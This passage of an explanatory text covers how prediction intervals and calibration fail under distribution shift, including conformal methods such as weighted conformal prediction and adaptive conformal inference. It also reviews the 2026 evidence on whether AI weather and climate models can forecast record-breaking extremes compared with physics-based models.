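where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles instead, the ends of the interval lie only 0.82 new standard deviations from the centre, which gives the 59% coverage mentioned earlier. In both cases the model goes on issuing the same interval with the same label of 90%, because the figure of 1.645 comes from the old errors.

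Ten outcomes are enough to detect the larger drop in coverage, from 90% to 36%. The probability that four or more of them fall outside their prediction intervals is about 1% if coverage is still 90%, and 97% if it is 36%.

Widening the interval to about ±3.3, twice its old width, restores 90% coverage after either change. After the rise in the mean, adding 2 to every forecast also restores coverage, without widening the interval. A method that corrects only the width can therefore restore coverage without making the forecasts more accurate.

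### Split conformal prediction

The interval of ±1.645 also depends on the errors being normal. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, needs no such assumption and works with any model. The split version has four steps:

- Fit the model on one part of the data.
- On n other cases, the calibration set, compute a score for each, such as the size of the model's error.
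- Let k be (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted share of misses. Take the k-th smallest score as q.
- For a new input, issue the model's prediction plus or minus q.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, k is 90, so q is the 90th smallest error.

The interval contains the true value exactly when the new case's score is at most q, and so is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. If the scores are exchangeable and have no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any rank. The probability of coverage is therefore k/(n + 1), which is 90/100 in the example. This probability doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, but a less accurate model gives wider intervals.

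The proof uses exchangeability only to show that a new score is equally likely to take any rank. After a permanent rise in errors, new scores tend to take the highest ranks, so this step fails, and collecting more cases from before the change does not help.

Adding the new errors to the old archive restores coverage slowly. After a rise of two standard deviations, coverage of new cases is about 47% when a tenth of the archive is new, and still only 80% when half of it is. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) introduced an alternative, which is to give older errors less weight according to a fixed rule. If each error's weight falls by 1% with every later reading, coverage in this example is back to about 84% after 100 new readings. However long the record, though, the weighted errors are equivalent to only about 200 equally weighted ones.

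### Weights for a known covariate shift

If only the frequencies of the inputs have changed, the owner can correct the interval before any new outcome arrives. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case the importance weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) that the bank used for its loan book. For a new input x, calibration case i receives the share

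pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x))

The remaining share, w(x) divided by the same total, goes to an infinite score that stands in for the new case's unknown score. The owner then sets q to the smallest value for which the scores up to q have a combined share of at least 1 − α.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They split the data at random 5,000 times and altered the mix of inputs in a second test set. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of the unaltered test cases and 82.2% of the altered ones. Weighting with the true ratio raised coverage of the altered cases to 90.8%, though coverage varied more between splits.

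It varied more because a few cases have most of the weight. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of cases as (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each case. In the loan book, 800 records with a weight of 0.5 and 200 with a weight of 3 count as only 500.

The weights fail for inputs outside the old range. As P(x) approaches zero, w(x) grows without limit. For a 90% interval, once w(x) exceeds a ninth of the combined weight of the calibration cases, the infinite score has more than a tenth of the total weight and the interval becomes infinitely wide. Such an interval is useless, but the user can at least see the problem. In practice the owner has to estimate the ratio, and a smooth estimate gives a finite weight to any input, including an applicant from a group to which the bank has never lent. The interval then looks normal, although none of the errors used to compute it came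 from such an applicant.

The method also assumes that P(y|x) has stayed the same. If only this relation changes, every weight is 1 and the method gives the ordinary interval, which has 36% coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also describes Podkopaev and Ramdas's weighted version for label shift, which likewise requires the owner to know the kind of shift.

### Adjusting the interval after every outcome

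Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change. Their method, usually shortened to ACI, replaces the fixed α with a level αₜ that moves after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. Each success raises it by 0.0005. The level holds steady on average only if one interval in ten misses.

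The guarantee follows from the fact that the level cannot run away. Below zero, the method issues an infinite interval, which cannot miss, so the level rises again. Above 1 it issues an empty set, which always misses, so the level falls. The total movement over T predictions is therefore limited, and since that movement equals γ times the sum of all the terms α − errₜ,

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

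For a starting level of 0.1, the right side is 181/T. This limit holds for any sequence of data, but it is loose for short records. It is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 predictions and 18 after 1,000.

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on forecasts of how much share prices would move each day, using scores from the latest 1,250 trading days. They examined 12 shares and plotted coverage over two-year windows for four of them. ACI's coverage stayed within the range that chance alone would produce, while the coverage of a version with a fixed level went far off target, for example for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis. They picked those four shares because the fixed version clearly failed on them, so the plots overstate how often a model's owner needs ACI. They report that ACI also did well on the other eight.

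### ACI after a permanent break

Suppose again that the true values rise by two standard deviations, and that the owner keeps using the old errors as scores. The table shows the average path of the level, ignoring random variation.

| Readings since the break | Level αₜ | Interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | ±1.64 | 36% |
| 16 | 0.06 | ±1.88 | 45% |
| 38 | 0.02 | ±2.33 | 63% |
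| 47 | 0.01 | ±2.58 | 72% |

The level would have to settle at 0.001 to give 90% coverage, but a single miss moves it by more than four times that amount, so it keeps dropping below zero and climbing back. In the long run, about a third of the intervals are infinitely wide and the finite ones cover about 85%, so overall coverage is exactly 90%.

The owner can avoid this by also replacing the scores. Once the stored errors all come from the new conditions, the level returns to about 0.1 and the interval to ±3.28. If the owner stores errors with their signs, the interval also moves up by 2 and regains its old width.

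A larger step shortens the first phase but makes the intervals less steady when the data are not changing. At γ = 0.005, the level varies around 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.015. At γ = 0.05, the standard deviation is nearly 0.05, so a nominal 90% interval is often an 85% or 95% interval.

Recovery is slower if the disturbance ends. While the old scores are still in use, the level rises from zero by at most 0.0005 per reading and takes about 140 readings to get halfway back to 0.1. The intervals are too wide during that time.

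### What the long-run guarantee leaves open

ACI guarantees coverage only on average over time. If 100 predictions have 36% coverage and the next 540 have 100%, the average is 90%, but that does not help someone who relied on the first 100. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one, though it holds when the shift is arbitrary and unknown.

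Average coverage can also meet its target when the intervals are useless. A method that gives the whole number line nine times in ten and an empty set the tenth time has 90% coverage without using any data. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, use sets of this kind to argue for a stricter measure. They add up the size of the gap between the actual probability of coverage and the target at every step, so a shortfall at one step cannot cancel an excess at another.

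ACI also needs every true outcome before its next step. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study forecasts whose outcomes arrive τ steps later. The method then amounts to τ separate copies of ACI used in turn, each updated once every τ steps. Adding the bounds for the copies gives a total bound τ times as large. With a delay of 20 steps and the settings above, the guarantee after 10,000 predictions permits average coverage as low as 54%. A bank that learns the outcome of each loan after a year gets no correction in the first year.

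They also simulated abrupt shifts that lasted 800 steps, using the latest 250 signed errors as scores. They measured how long coverage over the last 100 predictions stayed below 89%:

| Delay in steps | Mean rises by 2 standard deviations | Mean rises by 4 | Standard deviation doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 102 | 136 |
| 5 | 158 | 131 | 162 |
| 40 | 143 | 114 | 223 |

Coverage generally fell further with longer delays, so the shorter recovery times at some of them don't show that delay is harmless. El Halabi and Brandt also chose the step size for each delay based on its results, which an owner cannot do in advance. Because the 100-prediction window keeps early misses in the average for 100 steps, these times are better for comparing cases than for judging the true time to recovery.

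After a change in the mean, the intervals widened sharply, then narrowed as they moved to the new centre. After a rise in the standard deviation, they stayed wide, as they should when outcomes have become less predictable. Keeping only 100 errors instead of 250 sped up recovery in 24 of 28 settings where the mean shifted, but slowed it in 27 of 35 where the standard deviation rose. The smaller steps chosen for use with 100 errors probably account for part of the slowdown.

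### Newer methods for abrupt changes

A single step size has to work for both quiet periods and breaks. DriftOCP, a method by Liang and colleagues, instead keeps the threshold q fixed within each round of readings. The rounds last 3, 9, 27 and more readings, and the method sets q in each one from the scores of the round before. After each reading, it checks every recent stretch of the current round for too many or too few misses. If any stretch deviates by more than chance would explain, the method discards the old scores and starts again with a round of three readings.

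For T readings with N abrupt changes, the summed coverage gaps grow no faster than √((N + 1)T), apart from logarithmic factors. No method that sets its threshold from past scores can do better in the worst case. The theorem assumes independent readings, which excludes correlated series, and a model trained on separate data.

The alarm limit in the theorem is also far too high for practical use. For a change at reading 4,000, the alarm would go off only after more than 6,000 misses in a row. In their simulations, Liang and colleagues used a much lower limit, at which a fall in coverage to 36% triggers a restart after about 55 readings. The standard deviation of the simulated noise jumped from 0.5 to 2 and later to 3.5. DriftOCP's summed gaps were comparable to those of ACI with the best step size chosen in hindsight, and it stayed stable when nothing changed. These results support the approach,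 but the theorem does not cover the version they ran.

Another way to recover faster is to correct the stored errors. After a shift, a model that keeps learning improves, but the errors in its calibration set come from earlier, worse versions, which makes the intervals too wide. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents a method that recomputes past predictions with the current model. In a simulation with a shift at the 251st reading, ACI with this correction covered 90.5% of cases with an average width of 2.9. With four models whose past predictions were not recomputed, ACI covered 91% to 96% with widths of 3.9 to 6.3. The models also differed in other ways, so the narrower intervals can't be attributed to the correction alone. The correction also assumes that the old cases are still informative about the new relation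 once the model has changed.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, examine the drawbacks of guaranteeing long-run coverage when the data do not change. Even with perfect 90% intervals, the number of misses in 10,000 predictions varies by chance around 1,000, with a standard deviation of 30. A method that must keep the count closer to 1,000 has to widen or narrow its intervals merely to offset this chance variation.

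The guarantee requires the long-run share of misses to be within a constant times T^(−β) of α, so a larger β is stricter. If β is at most 1/2, a method can meet this requirement on any data and still, when the data never change, become accurate at the same rate as split conformal prediction. It does so by overriding the ordinary interval only when needed to meet the requirement. If β is above 1/2, the summed coverage gaps must grow at least as fast as T^β. ACI with a constant step has β = 1, so its coverage never settles.

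But the looser guarantee can delay correction after a break. If the constant is 1, a limit at β = 1/2 permits 100 excess misses by the 10,000th prediction. At 36% coverage, excess misses accumulate at 0.54 per prediction, so about 185 predictions could pass before the limit required a correction.

### The confidence of neural networks

Classifiers output probabilities rather than intervals, and the usual measure of their calibration is the expected calibration error. It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number fitted on held-out data. With logits of 2 and 0, a classifier has 88% confidence. Dividing the logits by 2 lowers this to 73% without changing the predicted class. But that number, like the rest of the training baseline, is fitted to the old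 distribution.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran what they believed to be the first rigorous large-scale comparison of such methods under shift. They found that calibration got worse even where accuracy partly held up, according to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026).

Later networks are better calibrated under shift. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them on real changes, such as new scanners, staining methods and locations. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and combining several networks improved calibration further. Methods designed for shifts were not reliably better than simple ones.

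For single networks, the most effective correction was to add some unrelated images, photographs of textures, to the data used for fitting the temperature. A set about a tenth the size of the calibration data was usually enough. These images have no right answer, so they presumably lower the fitted confidence, which helps when a shift has made the network overconfident. Adding them often worsened calibration on images from the old distribution, which matters if the shift is temporary but not if it is permanent. For combined networks, the extra images often worsened calibration even under shift.

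*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that the calibration of recent image networks stayed stable under severe shifts and in one test was better than on the original data. An underconfident network can produce this result even if its confidence does not respond to the shift. If its confidence stays at 80% while its accuracy falls from 88% to 80%, it becomes perfectly calibrated, and a further fall would make it overconfident.

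All these tests changed the images but not what the labels mean, so they provide no evidence about concept shift. Combining several networks is unlikely to help under concept shift, because they all learned the old relation between inputs and labels from the same records.

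## Predicting conditions that were never recorded

Prediction intervals and calibrated probabilities rely on past errors, and there are none for conditions that nobody has recorded. A model still produces predictions for such conditions by extrapolating beyond the range of its training data, which depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with those data. Weather forecasts are a good test of those assumptions because weather records are broken every year and the outcome is known within days.

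### How models continue beyond their data

Suppose a power company has records of cooling demand at temperatures up to 35°C, and the recorded demand equals the square of the number of degrees above 20°C, reaching 225 units at 35°C. A curve that keeps rising, to 400 units at 40°C, fits these records perfectly. So does one that stays at 225 units above 35°C because every air conditioner is already running at full power. In general, adding a function that is zero throughout the recorded range to a fitted function changes the predictions only outside that range. Any loss computed from the records, on training or test cases, is therefore the same with or without the addition.

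The prediction at 40°C therefore depends on the type of model:

- A decision tree divides the inputs into regions and predicts the average past outcome in each. Every temperature above the last dividing point falls in the same region, so the tree predicts about 225 units at 40°C, or slightly less because the region includes somewhat cooler days. Methods that average or add up many trees also level off.
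- A ReLU network consists of units that output zero below some threshold and rise in a straight line above it. With a finite number of units, the network's function has a finite number of straight pieces, so along any line leading away from the data it eventually continues straight. At 35°C the demand curve rises by 30 units per degree. If the network has learned that slope and no unit switches on or off beyond it, the prediction at 40°C is 225 + 5 × 30 = 375 units.

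If demand keeps following the square, the network's prediction is 25 units too low and the tree's is about 175 units too low. If demand levels off, the tree's prediction is nearly right and the network's is 150 units too high. The records contain no information about which will happen.

The recorded range is harder to define when there are many inputs. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) discuss two definitions in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The first is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training cases. With hundreds of inputs, even an unremarkable new case is very likely to fall outside it. The second definition, which they use, is stricter and counts a case as extrapolation only if at least one variable lies beyond its own recorded range. A hot day with a gale can fall outside the convex hull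 even if neither the heat nor the wind breaks a record, but the second definition would not count that day as extrapolation.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David and co-authors (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on a classifier's error under new conditions. Let the classifier choose between two answers using a rule h from a set H, and let P and Q again be the old and new distributions. Then

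error of h under Q ≤ error of h under P + Δ + λ

Any two rules in H disagree with some frequency under P and some frequency under Q. Δ is the largest difference between these two frequencies for any pair of rules. λ is the lowest sum of error under P and error under Q that any single rule in H can have.

To prove the bound, let g be the rule that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong under Q, either g is also wrong or the two rules disagree, so h's error under Q is at most g's error plus the frequency of disagreement there. The rules disagree at most Δ more often under Q than under P. Whenever they disagree under P, one of them is wrong, so their disagreement under P is at most the sum of their errors there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

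A model's owner can estimate the first term from old labelled cases and Δ from new unlabelled inputs, but λ depends on outcomes under the new conditions. In the loan book's concept shift, the applicants stay the same, so Δ is zero and only λ can raise the bound to cover the extra errors. The bank cannot calculate λ until it sees which loans default.

Outside the recorded range, Δ can also be so large that the bound is useless. Suppose each rule in H issues a heat warning above some temperature, all the old days were below 35°C, and all the new ones are between 36°C and 40°C. The rules with thresholds of 35°C and 41°C agree on every old day and disagree on every new one, so Δ is 1 and the bound permits an error rate of 100%, even though the 35°C rule may be right every time. The bound can show that a model will transfer safely, but a high value is not evidence that the model will fail and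 does not help an owner choose between the two thresholds.

### Physics, broad data and probabilities

Building in physics is one way to supply the missing assumptions. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the record* that the equations of atmospheric motion don't change when the weather passes a historical record. Other causal knowledge can also supply these assumptions. If the power company knows how many air conditioners there are and how much power each can draw, it can calculate the maximum demand before any day is hot enough to reach it. Physics-based models are still approximations. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, include finite resolution, systematic biases and simplified formulas for processes such as convection among their limits.

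Another approach is to train on data so broad that the new conditions have already occurred somewhere else. A temperature that London has never reached is ordinary in Seville, so a global model trained on data from both may be able to interpolate where a model trained only on London would have to extrapolate. Simulations can extend the range further, and Zhang and colleagues suggest training on physically plausible extremes from climate models.

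Probabilistic forecasting is less demanding because the model doesn't have to predict that a record will be broken. Its central estimate can lie within the historical range while it still gives a 10% chance of a value beyond that range, which is enough for a hospital to act on if it can prepare cheaply. But the forecast is useful only if such probabilities are about right, and this depends on how the model extrapolates the distribution beyond the recorded data.

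### The evidence that AI models fall short on records

Zhang and colleagues compared three AI weather models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. For each grid cell and calendar month, the researchers took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 as limits. They then looked for values beyond these limits in later data, sampled twice a day for every land cell outside Antarctica.

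In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The heat records made up less than one in 1,000 of the temperatures checked. They were also not independent, since one heatwave can break the record in many neighbouring cells.

Over all days, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all three AI models predicted wind better. But for record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and narrowed after five.

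The AI forecasts were generally too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. They also predicted too few records. HRES had a nearly constant error on cold records and only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. Unlike a decision tree, a neural network has no such cap built into its structure.

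The pattern was the same across regions and seasons, and in 2018, when temperatures in the tropical Pacific were developing differently. The version of GraphCast tested on 2020 was trained on data up to 2019, which already included some values beyond the 1979–2017 limits.

### Why even a perfect average looks too low

Several replies in 2026 argued that this comparison favoured HRES. Most deterministic AI models learn by minimising squared error, which pushes their forecasts towards the average of all possible outcomes. If 36°C and 42°C are equally likely, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39°C, a temperature that may never occur. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it would forecast something close to 36°C or 42°C.

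Selecting days by their outcome makes an unbiased forecast look biased. Suppose the correct forecast distribution for each of many days is normal with a mean of 39°C and a standard deviation of 1°C, and a model always forecasts 39°C. Its average error over all the days is zero. The table shows what happens if a researcher keeps only the days hotter than a certain temperature.

| Days kept | Share of all days | Average temperature on them | Forecast too low by |
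|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40°C | 16% | 40.5°C | 1.5°C |
| Above 41°C | 2.3% | 41.4°C | 2.4°C |
| Above 42°C | 0.13% | 42.3°C | 3.3°C |

The apparent error grows by about 0.9°C for each degree of margin, although no forecaster with the same information could give a better average. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that, for a given forecast, raising the cutoff never reduces the bias. An error that grows with the margin is therefore not enough to show that a model has a cap.

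Averaging physics-based forecasts produces the same effect. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with the average of ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 50 physics-based forecasts with slightly different starting points. On days with record heat, HRES predicted higher temperatures than that average in more than 80% of cases and had a much smaller error. Both come from ECMWF's physics-based system, so a lack of physics cannot explain the difference.

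This argument should explain least at short lead times, when the range of possible outcomes is narrow. If the forecast is 39.7°C with a standard deviation of 0.3°C, it is on average less than half a degree too low on days that pass 40°C. Yet Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap in the first few days, so something else must have contributed.

They had anticipated part of the objection and repeated the test on cases where HRES and a version of GraphCast both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was still better, but the result depends on which data are treated as the truth.

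### Two versions of the true weather

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed a common practice and scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather that HRES starts from. Neither reference is a direct observation. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored all the models against each reference separately, on a coarser grid and with records from 1979 to 2019. The table gives the typical error of two-day forecasts on ERA5's 2020 records.

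| Forecast | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against ECMWF's analysis (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against ECMWF's analysis (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, HRES is the worst of the four models when scored against ERA5 and the best when scored against ECMWF's analysis, even though the forecasts and events are the same. If each model is scored against its own reference, as in the original study, HRES does best, with 0.87 compared with at least 1.42 for the others. The order also reversed between references on heat records that both HRES and an AI model had forecast. This explains why the check by Zhang and colleagues, which used ECMWF's analysis, favoured HRES.

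HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records, whichever reference was used. The argument about selection still applies to wind, and when both kinds of model forecast a wind record, the AI models did better against ERA5. But the evidence that the AI models really do worse is stronger for wind than for heat.

### Misses and false alarms

Scoring only the days with records also rewards a forecaster for predicting too many, because it leaves out every false alarm. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, measured both kinds of mistake. Their co-authors include the first author of the study that started the dispute. They tested AI models adapted to ECMWF's analysis on weather in 2022, with these results for heat records:

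| Forecast | Records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast per 100 observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 152 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 37 |

When scored only on the days with records, HRES generally had the lowest error. On a score that also counts false alarms, it did considerably worse than every AI model at longer lead times. But that score is also biased, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when the forecast and the outcome are equally far on opposite sides of the record. A city that fears an unannounced heatwave more than a needless warning would want misses penalised more heavily.

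Once errors in level and frequency were separated out, the forecasts from HRES, GraphCast and Aurora contained roughly equal amounts of information about records. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how readily each model predicts an extreme. A weather service can partly correct for this by issuing warnings at a different forecast temperature.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) corrected the forecasts in this way before comparing them in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. They converted each model's single values into the probability distributions that best fitted the 2020 outcomes, requiring that a higher forecast never led to a lower distribution. GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed at thresholds as extreme as past records. Because they fitted the distributions to the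 same outcomes used for scoring, the results show each model's potential. A weather service would have to fit the correction on earlier years, which contain few events of the kind it is trying to predict.

### Two tests of AI ensembles

The newest AI models produce ensembles, so researchers can compare them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on equal terms. Van Velthoven and colleagues did this for four AI ensembles, using forecasts of the land weather of 2022 made two to ten days ahead. They defined records from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2021 and scored every case, whether or not a record was broken. For every level beyond the record, their main score squares the difference between the forecast probability of exceeding that level and the outcome, which is 1 if the weather exceeded it and 0 if it did not. A forecast probability of 30% gives a penalty of 0.49 if the level was exceeded and 0.09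 if it was not, so both misses and false alarms count.

All four AI ensembles had better temperature scores against ERA5. At two days, the improvement was 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. At ten days, it fell to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold.

For wind forecasts two days ahead, three of the ensembles scored 16% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble, but the fourth, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, scored 29% worse. At ten days ahead, two of those three scored slightly worse than the physics-based ensemble on winds far beyond the record.

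The AI ensembles' advantage for heat grew with the margin above the record, reaching 55% to 62% at two standard deviations. Most of that gain came from days on which nothing so extreme happened, so it isn't strong evidence against a cap. The physics-based ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times as often as it appeared in ERA5, and the AI ensembles were penalized less for false alarms. In the only 28 cases where such heat did occur, the forecast distributions of WeatherNext 2, one of the AI ensembles, scored 18% worse than those of the physics-based ensemble.

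When scored against ECMWF's analysis, the three AI ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble at the edge of the heat record and better further out. Because the records came from ERA5, a physics-based model with a slightly different average climate may also have been at a disadvantage throughout.

Wessel and colleagues studied only heat, using a finer grid and forecasts up to five days ahead. They tested the operational versions of GenCast and WeatherNext 2, both adapted to ECMWF's analysis, and scored the forecasts against that analysis. They also included a version of the physics-based ensemble with a statistical correction fitted on 2018 and 2019, because weather services rarely issue raw forecasts. At three days, WeatherNext 2's probabilities of a heat record scored 24% better than those of the raw physics-based ensemble. GenCast's scored 21% better,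 and the corrected ensemble's 14% better.

Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the raw physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. After correction, the physics-based ensemble did as well as the AI ensembles, at 9% to 16%. Simple statistics fitted to past errors can therefore remove much of the raw ensemble's shortfall without a new forecasting model.

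The choice of reference also affected these results. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and ECMWF's analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Measured against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble gave better record probabilities than the AI ensembles three days ahead, while the AI ensembles did better three and a half days ahead. An older GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern, beating the physics-based ensemble against ERA5 but doing worst of all against ECMWF's analysis.

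Wessel and colleagues also compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles' probabilities of record heat were 7% to 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's three days ahead and 16% to 19% better three and a half days ahead. About half of the station records were still hotter than every AI forecast, while 62% to 63% were hotter than every physics-based forecast. Stations are the most independent reference in the dispute, although ERA5 and ECMWF's analysis both use their measurements. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation, but show that such limits do not currently make AI forecasts of record heat worse than those of the operational physics-based ensemble.

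Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and found that physics-based models still predict records better than AI models. Only a handful of those studies dealt with records, and nearly all of that handful used deterministic models. The review also left out preprints, including the two ensemble studies, so it doesn't contradict them. The evidence now better supports the view that AI ensembles can assign useful probabilities to local heat records. The evidence for wind is mixed and comes from one year.

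### Storms the model had never seen

An event that sets a local record may resemble events elsewhere in a global model's training data, so the tests above do not show how much the models depend on those similar events. The most direct way to find out is to remove a kind of event from the training data. Messori and colleagues report that Sun and co-authors did this in a 2025 paper in the journal PNAS, training the AI model FourCastNet without strong tropical cyclones. The model then had difficulty predicting storms of Category 5, the highest class. Zhang and colleagues report that it performed substantially better on cyclones when the training data included such storms. Although weaker cyclones obey the same physics, the model did not generalise from them to the strongest ones.

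Scher and Messori (2019) had earlier found the same result in a much simpler system, the three Lorenz-63 equations, whose solutions trace an irregular double loop. A neural network trained on the whole loop reproduced it almost perfectly. When they removed part of the loop from the training data, the network performed very poorly on that part.

The 2024 rainfall in Dubai supports the case for broad data. It was about twice the highest amount in the training data for the region, yet GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model forecast it up to eight days ahead. Messori and colleagues report that Sun and co-authors, in a second study (2026), attribute the successful forecasts to dynamically similar events in other regions, an effect they call "translocation". This explains one event after the fact, and confirming it would require training a version of GraphCast without those similar events. But it fits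 the cyclone experiment, where the model failed because it had no comparable storms to learn from.

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones without removing anything from the training data. For each storm, they estimated how much probability an ensemble gave to the positions where the storm was later observed. In 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, did better than ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms that could be compared, and GenCast did better on 78%. These scores cover only the ensemble members in which a tracking program found the storm, but the program also found storms more often in the AI forecasts.

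Both AI models were less successful with intensity, underestimating the strongest winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of ECMWF's analysis. ERA5 also underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and the AI models' intensities remained close to ERA5's even after their builders had adapted them to the operational analysis. Part of the apparent failure to extrapolate may therefore be an error the models learned from ERA5, which training on a broader archive with the same error would not correct.

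### A record day and a different climate

All these tests cover brief events in a slowly changing climate. They give a weather model three advantages that it would lose in a permanently different climate.

Each weather forecast starts from the latest observations. If a region has warmed by one degree since the training period, the starting state already includes that warming, and the model only has to predict the next few days of change. A climate simulation runs for decades on its own output, so a small error in how the model responds to warmth can build up.

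Even on the day a record is set, most of the atmosphere is also in a familiar state. Fewer than one in 1,000 land temperatures in the 2020 data were heat records, even though meteorologists have already had to update their climate normals to keep up with warming. However, if the temperature of a patch of sea in a given month varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, and all seas warm by 4°C, that patch will be eight standard deviations above its old average, and so will the patches around it.

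Similar events elsewhere also become scarcer. A cool sea that warms from 15°C to 19°C resembles other seas in the old data, though with different sunlight and winds. But when the warmest tropical waters warm by 4°C, the old data contain no similar place.

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026), a project to compare AI climate models, tested this situation with eight models from six groups. Some of the models combine learned parts with physical equations. The learned parts could be trained only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. Each model then simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, given the observed sea temperatures and sea ice, so the last ten years tested it on new data. In further simulations, the organisers raised all sea temperatures by 2°C or 4°C.

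Over the historical period, the AI models reproduced the climate and its response to changing sea temperatures about as well as a conventional physics-based model, although some underestimated the warming trend. Their predictions roughly agreed within the recorded range but diverged with the warmer seas, which were outside it, as the two demand curves did above 35°C. The training data they shared therefore did not determine what they predicted for the warmer seas.

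Divergence between models doesn't show which are wrong, and there are no observations of such a world to compare them with. Physics-based models can give a plausible range. In these, land generally warms more than the sea, so a simulation in which the land cooled while the seas warmed would be implausible, even if the model had reproduced the past decade well.

Henn and colleagues had expected large biases or even instability in this test, unless a model's design prevented them. They caution that poor results with much warmer seas may be weak evidence of how useful a model is in a climate close to today's.

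The choice of inputs makes the results harder to interpret. The models did not receive the carbon dioxide concentration, because it rose steadily throughout the training period and a model could have used it to work out the date. The model could then have memorised when particular events happened, such as strong El Niños, instead of learning what causes them. The models can still pick up the effects of carbon dioxide indirectly, because the seas warmed as the concentration rose.

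In an invented example, each degree of sea warming heats the land by 1.2°C, and the carbon dioxide that accompanied each degree in the record heated the land directly by a further 0.3°C. A model whose only input is sea temperature learns a response of 1.5°C per degree. If the seas warm by 4°C without extra carbon dioxide, the model predicts 6°C of warming on land, but the correct figure is 4.8°C. Its prediction would be correct if carbon dioxide rose in the same proportion as in the record. The model has learned how two quantities were related under one historical mix of causes, much as the bank's model did when nobody recorded its applicants' employment.

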